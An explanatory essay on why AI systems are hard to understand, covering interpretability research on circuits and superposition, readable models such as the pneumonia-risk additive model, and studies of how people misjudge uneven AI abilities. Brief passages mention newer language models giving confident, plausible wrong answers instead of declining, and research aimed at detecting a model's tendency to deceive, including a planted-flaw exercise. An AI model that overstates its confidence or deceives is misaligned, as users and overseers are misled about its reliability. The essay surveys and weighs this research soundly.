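Some of the features were unexpected. Certain neurons respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Burrell worried that networks compute with patterns people have no words for. This pattern had no name either, but a sentence is enough to explain it.

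Universality has much weaker support. Olah and colleagues had seen a couple of simple features recur in several image networks, and they call this evidence anecdotal.

The essay's car detector is a good example of a circuit. An earlier layer of InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to windows and neurons that respond to wheels. Olah mentions a third kind, for the body of a car, in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The car neuron multiplies these responses by weights that depend on where in the patch each part appears, adds them up and applies ReLU. Windows count in favour of a car near the top of the patch, and wheels near the bottom. With invented weights, and with each part either present (1) or absent (0), a simplified version would be:

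car = ReLU(windows at top + body + wheels at bottom − 2)

The result is 1 if all three parts are present and 0 otherwise. An upside-down car has its wheels at the top and its windows at the bottom, so only the body counts and the result is 0. Someone who had read these weights could predict, without testing it, that the detector would miss an overturned car.

In the next layer, InceptionV1 has no separate car neuron. It spreads the car feature across several neurons that respond mainly to dogs, an arrangement called superposition. Olah and colleagues suggested that this does the network little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Anyone who labelled those neurons "dog" after looking at a few photographs would have the wrong model of how the network works.

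### Missing science rather than missing access

A developer can record every weight and intermediate value in a network, change any of them and run the same input again, whereas a brain scientist can record only a tiny fraction of a living person's neurons. On this view, nothing about the network is hidden from developers, and they fail to understand it only because science has not yet found a method for making sense of it.

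In his talk, Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into machine instructions that are very hard to read. Training produces something like the machine instructions directly, without source code, and Olah wants to work backwards to a readable version. He suspects this is harder than reconstructing the core of the Linux operating system with no prior knowledge of it, but he objects to treating "very hard" as "impossible".

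The analogy is helpful, but it assumes part of what Olah needs to show. Linux has a readable version because people wrote its source code, but a network may not have one. The argument about access also applies only to people who have the weights, and companies keep the weights of many leading models secret.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei calls this lack of understanding unprecedented but argues that researchers can overcome it. He repeats Olah's saying that these systems are grown more than they are built, since nobody designs their inner structure. Amodei wants researchers to develop the equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. In 2025 he was willing to bet that they would manage this within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

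His optimism rests mainly on recent work on circuits and on an exercise in finding flaws. Researchers at Anthropic had traced some of the steps by which a language model answers a question. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". In the exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

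Amodei acknowledges that much remains to be found. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million internal features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized models, but he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be about 3% of them at most. Anthropic found the features with sparse autoencoders, which look for combinations of neurons with a single clear meaning, although Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons work about as well. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic hopes that explaining its models will win it customers. But scanning a model for problems is a more modest goal than reading it completely. A doctor can find a tumour without understanding the whole body, and a developer who detected a tendency to deceive would have a better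 mental model of what the system will do, even without understanding most of the network.

### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should often avoid the problem by building models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that any simple explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. A person who receives an explanation usually cannot tell whether it is wrong for their case.

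An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, without using race itself. If so, the journalists' model would not be a faithful explanation, because it would not identify what produced the scores.

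Rudin's best-known claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests). COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who wrongly assumes that the score reflects the charge may give the charge too little weight. That mistake is hard to make when the judge can read all three rules.

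She adds that people can make readable models more accurate because they can see what is wrong with them. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting errors in the data and training again. Its most accurate models were simple.

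Rudin relies heavily on her own projects, and she claims only that simple models often match complex ones. Breiman's comparison of forests with single trees partly supports this, since the forests did only very slightly better on diabetes data but clearly better on breast cancer data.

Readable models can be much richer than three rules. An additive model gives each input feature its own function and adds up the results:

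score = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + selected pairs, such as f12(x1, x2)

Here x1 might be a patient's age and x2 their heart rate. Training determines the shape of each function, which a person can draw as a graph. To see how an age of 70 affects the model's output, a reader finds 70 on the age graph and reads off the height.

The pairs are for features whose effects depend on each other. The earlier rule "exactly one input is on" shows why they are necessary. Without a pair term, the scores for "both off" and "both on" must have the same total as the scores for the two cases with one input on, because each total contains f1(0), f1(1), f2(0) and f2(1) once. The rule requires totals of 0 and 2, so no choice of f1 and f2 can produce it. A single pair term, a table of four numbers, can.

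### Asthma and pneumonia

The most famous argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project in which Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The predictions would let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains what happened.

Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which every graph is a straight line. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing gives 0.5.

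The team also tried a method that learned readable rules, though it was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, which was startling because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. If a hospital had treated them at home because of their "low risk", they would have lost the care that lowered it.

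The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by training again without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but a person could fix this by changing one weight.

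About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. The researchers also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
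|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models performed almost as well as the unreadable ones in these comparisons, but the table includes no neural networks. In the 1990s, neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, slightly more than the additive model did. Their 0.09 advantage was on a different dataset.

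The asthma pattern was easy to see in the new model, and a doctor could remove or redraw the graph. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, perhaps because these patients, too, got faster or more intensive care. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, suggests that the old neural network had probably learned a similar pattern for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the rule-learning method had found no rules about either.

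Readers still needed knowledge from outside the model to interpret the graphs. The heart-rate graph looks very odd to anyone who doesn't know that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for a rate that was normal or not measured. Nothing in the asthma graph shows that intensive care was the cause. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana pointed out that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under their usual care. It becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

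The model also has 56 graphs and heat maps, while Rudin cites research suggesting people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A doctor can check the graphs one by one for mistakes, but may still find it hard to predict the total for a given patient.

### Readable models of language

Additive models work well when people have already done the hard part of choosing meaningful inputs. Age and asthma are meaningful on their own, but the brightness of one pixel is not. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and even a pair is little help in judging whether the image contains a loop, which depends on dozens of pixels at once. Words pose the same problem because their meaning depends on the words around them. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought large gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can make them partly readable without losing accuracy. No list of rules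 or additive model handles language nearly as well as a modern chatbot.

A developer who wants a readable language model therefore has to start with a network and make it simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, normally use nearly all their weights, so each neuron has thousands of connections. The team trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers hoped that neurons with few connections would be less likely to mix unrelated features.

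They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do it while they held everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted Python equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit that does this has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and removing it makes the model fail at the task.

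Another circuit led to a prediction that the model's usual behaviour would not have suggested. Python lists can contain other lists, so the model must sometimes close two brackets instead of one. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and closes two if the average is high enough. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. In a list of 40 symbols, the same two brackets give 0.05, and the model closes only one. The researchers predicted that long lists would cause this mistake, and they did, even in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the mistake too. This is strong evidence that reading a mechanism can reveal failures on unfamiliar inputs that a rough summary of past behaviour cannot.

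Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. The team has also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one.

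In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much of a sparse model people can read. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short test for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'", and the researchers checked the test on new text. They found reliable descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

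Sparse training clearly helps, but about six in seven weights in the better model still had no reliable description. Some may have a simple role that the method missed because its tests could refer only to nearby words. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### From readable parts to a readable whole

A circuit can be easy to read and still misrepresent the network it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's experiment with models trained on simple English stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then used the same kind of search on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between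 "he" and "she", took about ten. The search had evidently assembled a mechanism that the model did not normally use.

Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori's version also set the removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI had used their average values. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though much larger ones. This criticism doesn't undermine the bracket result, because the predicted mistakes appeared in the complete model. Circuits that haven't passed such a test deserve more suspicion.

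Even faithful circuits might not explain the whole network. Olah and colleagues admit that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a model's behaviour. They expected that researchers could connect the two with enough effort, but did not show this. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of one researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Amodei expects a large model to contain millions of circuits. At a day each, and 250 working days a year, a million circuits would take one person 4,000 years. AI systems could do much of this work, and Anthropic already uses them to label features, but someone would still have to make sense of a million descriptions and of how the circuits affect one another. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is what defenders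 of the complexity view believe.

They also suggest a less ambitious approach, building a sparse model of just one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. A developer could then study only the part of a network that matters most. But this protects people only from dangers somebody has thought to look for, and the pneumonia team rejected its neural networks because of the unforeseen ones.

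## The view that the fault lies in how people learn about the system

Some researchers think people misjudge trained systems because of how they learn to predict them, whatever the weights contain. People learn to predict a car or a colleague by watching what it or they do, without needing to understand the gearbox or see inside the colleague's brain. Similarly, they watch a chatbot answer a few questions and draw conclusions about what else it can do. But they learned to draw such conclusions by watching other people, so the conclusions may be wrong for a chatbot.

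Kandul (2023) points out that a person can predict an AI system's performance from its past accuracy. Bonezzi (2022) adds that human decision-makers are often as much of a black box as algorithms. People feel they understand a human's decision better because they project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto algorithms, but Bonezzi considers this feeling an illusion. The illusion probably does little harm between colleagues, because people think in broadly similar ways and someone who guesses from their own case will often be right.

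One such guess is that someone who can solve a hard problem can also solve an easier one. Employers don't check whether an engineer who can do calculus can also add. This assumption is so reliable for humans that people rarely notice making it, but training doesn't guarantee that it holds for a language model.

### How one answer changes expectations about another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a language model's answers. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that a model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The human generalization function is the step from seeing one answer to forming a new belief about another question. The researchers did not name the model, so participants could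 not rely on a product's reputation.

The survey produced 18,972 of these judgements, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. The tasks came from two standard collections of test questions and ranged from school subjects and law to reasoning puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their beliefs. People have no reason, for instance, to revise their view of a system's arithmetic after seeing its answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used those pairs more often. The survey is a good record of how people change their beliefs, but it exaggerates how often they do.

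People generalised in fairly consistent ways. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81, where random guessing gives 0.5. A simple method that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right scored 0.60. The average probability of a belief change that BERT predicted was 0.46 after errors and 0.32 after correct answers, and in the survey responses, too, people changed their beliefs more often after errors. One pair of questions suggests why. If a model correctly answers a basic question about colour, people learn almost nothing about whether it can do advanced chemistry, but if it gets the colour question wrong, they are likely to conclude that it can't do the chemistry either.

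### Why a better model can do worse

Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues point out that users choose their own questions, and that the choice depends on what they believe about the model. A model's performance in use is therefore

performance = sum over all questions x of h(x) × t(x)

where h(x) is the share of the user's questions that are x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. On a fixed test, h is the same for every model. In practice, a user who misjudges a model also changes h.

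Their example involves two models, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose there are 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can answer only the arithmetic questions. Its user sees this, asks it nothing else, and gets 100 right answers out of 100. Model B can answer the arithmetic and multivariable questions, but not the single-variable ones. Its user sees it solve multivariable problems, which students learn after single-variable calculus, and naturally assumes it can do the rest. The user asks all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers, or 67%. Model B can do everything Model A can and more, but its user gets a smaller share of right answers.

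Model B gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while Model A gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones. The user of Model B is therefore worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as a wrong medical dose might. If one wrong answer cancels the benefit of one right answer, the two models are equally useful.

Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible for any two models where one can answer everything the other can, as long as neither is perfect or useless. But the proof shows only that some pattern of use would reverse the ranking, not whether people use models that way.

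To find out, they scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs matched what the models could do. If a person believes with probability b that an answer will be right, the model scores b when the answer is right and α × (1 − b) when it is wrong, where α sets how much wrong answers matter. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if b is greater than α × (1 − b), that is, if b is above α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Five of the eight models scored as follows.

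| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 90% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

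The second half of that result is fragile. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that the average belief in its success on those questions was a little over 60%. The average for Alpaca, a far weaker model, was only one or two percentage points lower. The researchers estimated each score from 500 pairs of questions, so a difference this small may not be real. The beliefs in this step also came from BERT, fitted to the survey, not from people who had watched GPT-4, and all eight models are now old.

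The survey contains more direct evidence of the problem. Participants who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 (70B) got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly said that Hume based morality on sympathy, which made participants more confident about its moral judgement. But it failed to say which was clearly wrong, stabbing somebody in the heart or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school.

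### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose a rule that people may be following when they generalise like this. People judge one another by imagining that a person's ability and a task's difficulty each lie on a single scale. On these assumptions, some results are much more informative than others.

Suppose a strong pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 70% and 10%. A teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees the pupil attempt one problem.

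| Result | Chance for a strong pupil | Chance for a weak pupil | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 5% | 30% | 14% |

A teacher learns most about a pupil when the pupil solves a hard problem or fails an easy one. This reasoning is sound for pupils, and modern school tests use statistical models built on the same assumptions. Dreyfuss and Raux call it "human projection" when people make the mistake of applying this reasoning to AI, judging difficulty by what humans find hard.

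They tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems, mostly from an international school mathematics test for younger pupils, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, while the adults solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems, however hard people found them. The 911 people who predicted its performance overestimated it on the easiest problems, giving it about a 90% chance of success, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it about 65%.

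Participants also updated their beliefs much as the teacher in the example would. The researchers estimated that seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that 90% of adults fail raised people's expectations by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one that 10% fail. Seeing it fail the easier problem lowered their expectations by about 6 points more than seeing it fail the harder one. Neither difference was justified, because a problem's difficulty for humans was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

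Projection can lead to all-or-nothing decisions. If an AI system does better than people at one kind of task, someone who projects fully will infer that it has more ability overall and so is better at the other kinds too. In another experiment, participants could assign school problems to people or to an AI system. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best choice was to assign the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants practised on 60 problems with feedback before making a final choice.

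For 59 participants, the researchers gave the system a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, and showed its example answers as if someone were typing them. For another 58, they presented it as a "black box" and avoided any human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants used the system for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The black-box group also made the best choice more often, at 73% compared with 55%.

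These groups were small, and the effect on good decisions was less robust than the effect on overuse. An earlier round with 309 participants also found less overuse with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. The researchers suspected that many participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level in the second round. Overusing AI also lowered scores only slightly. On ten problems of each kind, the best choice would give an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 for using AI on everything and 10.1 for never using it.

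People may refuse good systems for the same reason. Dreyfuss and Raux worked with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey is usually helpful but sometimes misreads a question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers used pairs of real mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. Among parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones.

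The same issue arises on railways, where the stakes are higher. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked participants to rate an AI system meant to spot people near the tracks. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when it missed someone a human would easily have seen. Missing an easily visible person doesn't necessarily mean that the system misses more people overall, but a safety inspector would have good reason to want to know about it.

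### Expecting a machine to have human traits

People project human choices onto models, as well as human ideas of which tasks are difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make in a series of decision problems. On a scale where 0 is the average human choice and 1 is the model's actual average choice, the average predictions fell between 0.08 and 0.20, so participants evidently expected the model to choose very much as people do. For example, if people chose 40 on average and the model chose 60, the average predictions would be between 41.6 and 44.

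People also expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence against this. They also tended to overestimate the system's performance relative to their own. Because abilities tend to go together in people, it is reasonable to start by expecting the same of an AI system, but it is a mistake to keep expecting it after seeing evidence to the contrary.

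A short description can lead people to attribute a mind to a machine. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI system as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient made people attribute more thought and emotion to it than describing it as autonomous did. It also made the system seem more autonomous, although the description had not mentioned autonomy. The experiments did not test what people thought the system could do, so they show only that people told of one human trait readily infer others. Companies that give chatbots names and friendly voices may encourage the kind of inference that misled Morgan's users.

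### Errors on easy questions

The mathematics problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's study are an extreme case, since their difficulty for people did not help to predict ChatGPT's errors at all. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, found that difficulty for people usually does help. The researchers tested 32 models from three families, the latest of them versions of GPT-4 from 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about the locations of cities, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. They rated each item by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. Almost everywhere, models made more errors on the items people expected to be harder.

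The two findings are compatible. Zhou's items covered a much wider range of difficulty, from sums a child could do to additions of 100-digit numbers and graduate-level chemistry. Across such a range, people are right to expect more errors on harder tasks. But they also assume that the models will get sufficiently easy tasks right, and Zhou and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, however low. Most of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 came on medium and hard items, and its performance on easy ones barely changed.

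Better performance can make a system harder to judge. The earliest models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later ones could add numbers with more than 50 digits, so people reasonably started to trust them with arithmetic. But such a model might still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong while answering "3913 + 92 =" correctly.

A good colleague makes their limits easier to find by saying when they don't know. Zhou and colleagues counted how often models avoided answering, and found that developers had largely trained this out of the newer ones. Newer models tended to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones would ramble or fail to answer. Models seldom avoided hard questions much more often than easy ones. Asking a model how sure it is may not help either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which language models mostly reported confidence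 of 80% to 100%, whether or not they were right.

Users could still protect themselves by checking the answers, but Zhou's participants often accepted wrong ones. Checking was a reliable safeguard only for easy additions and a fairly wide range of anagrams, because anyone can check those quickly. Most participants were not experts, and the researchers left out models that use tools or more elaborate reasoning. A current chatbot that runs a calculator should get 3913 + 92 right, but a different task can mislead its user in the same way.

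### The jagged frontier

Professionals can also misjudge AI on their own kind of work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report an experiment, first described in a 2023 working paper, in which they randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

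On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as generating ideas for products, the consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), solving it meant combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

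Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm. Tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, even within one piece of work. The researchers think the consultants in their study relied too heavily on GPT-4 because they could not see where the boundary was. They also note that developers offered little guidance, so people had to learn by trial and error and from online forums.

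The experiment shows that using GPT-4 can make skilled people worse at a familiar kind of task. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens at work, because the researchers deliberately chose the harmful case. The result is also based on the consultants' answers, not their predictions of what GPT-4 could do, so some may have suspected that it was wrong and accepted its answer anyway to save time.

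### Are newer models still uneven?

Unevenness persists in models much newer than GPT-4. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found an example using 17 kinds of visual task that people solve by looking back and forth across a picture, such as following a tangled rope from end to end or counting separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph.

Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 pictures. The best of the six AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% overall and zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Someone who had watched it write difficult software would probably have expected it to be able to follow a rope in a picture. Three AI agents that could write and run their own image-processing code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

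The test has only five pictures of each kind, and a count that is off by one earns no credit. Zhang and colleagues also looked for tasks that need a skill they suspected the models lacked. As with the consultants' business case, the results show that large gaps exist but not how often users encounter them.

Gaps also appear in ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that write code very well but are poor at making decisions about a program's overall structure and at reorganising code across several files. A human programmer who writes excellent code is usually competent at both.

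A system can behave differently from one run to the next, even on the same task. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on an automated assessment task in medical education. Several were flawless on one run and failed to complete the task on another. A user who saw only a flawless run would have had no reason to doubt the model. This is a problem for any account that blames users' reasoning, because no one can infer from a single success how often a system will fail.

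### When failures have no simple pattern

The user of Model B could have avoided every mistake by learning one fact, that the model can't do single-variable calculus. The example therefore favours the view that people's inferences are at fault. Critics can reply that a real system's abilities may follow no simple pattern, in which case better reasoning cannot find one.

Suppose two systems each answer 80% of questions correctly across 100 topics. The first is always right on 80 topics and always wrong on the other 20, so a user who asks one question on each topic will know when to rely on it. The second is right 80% of the time within every topic, and its errors follow no pattern the user can detect. The user can learn only that it is right 80% of the time, no matter how many answers they check. If the user needs 95% accuracy, the first system is useful for 80 topics and the second for none,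 although both get the same score on a test. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that a model's value depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the places where it is reliable.

Real systems seem to lie somewhere between the two. Zhou's team found that human difficulty predicts errors fairly well, so the errors are not random from a user's point of view. The failures in the visual test can also be described fairly briefly, since the models do badly when they have to keep returning to a picture. A person who knew this could better predict what the models will do without knowing anything about the weights. But researchers needed specially designed pictures to find the pattern, and nobody could have worked it out from how well the models write code. The view that people learn badly is convincing about projection, which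 makes their expectations worse than the evidence warrants. It is much less convincing as a complete explanation, because even a perfect reasoner would need more evidence than most users see.

Developers could also try to make systems fail where people expect them to, which would not depend on users becoming better at inference. Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting data on which tasks people find difficult and which errors they overlook, then using it in training. They also want models to decline more of the questions they cannot answer. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the kind of failure matters as well as the number, and that people need to be able to detect and understand failures. Like Model A, a model trained this way might answer fewer questions correctly and still be more useful.

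Failures that look random from outside may still have a pattern inside the network. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes small networks whose main task depended on an intermediate quantity. Training on the main task gave them a patchy version of that quantity, accurate mostly where the task required it. Their average error was tiny, but they failed on inputs the researchers constructed, and many of their mistakes fell close to the cut-offs between categories. The patchy quantity explained only part of the failures. Even so, someone who knew the cut-offs could have predicted some errors that would have seemed random to someone who saw only the answers.

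## What researchers find when they open a network

Researchers could find those cut-offs because the networks were small and had a known task. In a large network, they first have to work out what the neurons respond to. The standard example of this difficulty is a neuron in InceptionV1, the photograph classifier that Olah and colleagues studied in "Zoom In". The neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings. Nobody can tell from its value alone whether a photograph contains a cat or a car. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes neurons like it as a roadblock to tracing circuits from neuron to neuron.

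For years, the leading explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated things was superposition, the idea that features share neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote "Zoom In", argued that he and others had misread the evidence. If he is right, people can read many neurons directly, without first needing a tool to separate the features.

### Five features in two neurons

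If each neuron in a 1,000-neuron network had one meaning, the network could represent at most 1,000 concepts. It can represent more if each concept is a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts represented by two neurons.

The values of two neurons can serve as coordinates on a plane. Five features, A to E, can each be assigned a direction from the centre, spaced 72 degrees apart. When only A is active, at strength 1, the neurons' values are the coordinates of the point one unit from the centre in A's direction. To read a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of the point one unit out in that feature's direction, then adds the two results. The sum equals the cosine of the angle between A's direction and the direction of the feature being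 read. It is 1 for A, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each of A's two neighbours, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other two features.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The readings of 0.31 are interference, because B and E are not active. The network can remove this interference by ignoring any reading of 0.31 or less (the exact cosine is 0.309). In the first two rows, this leaves only the active features, so two neurons have stored five features without confusion.

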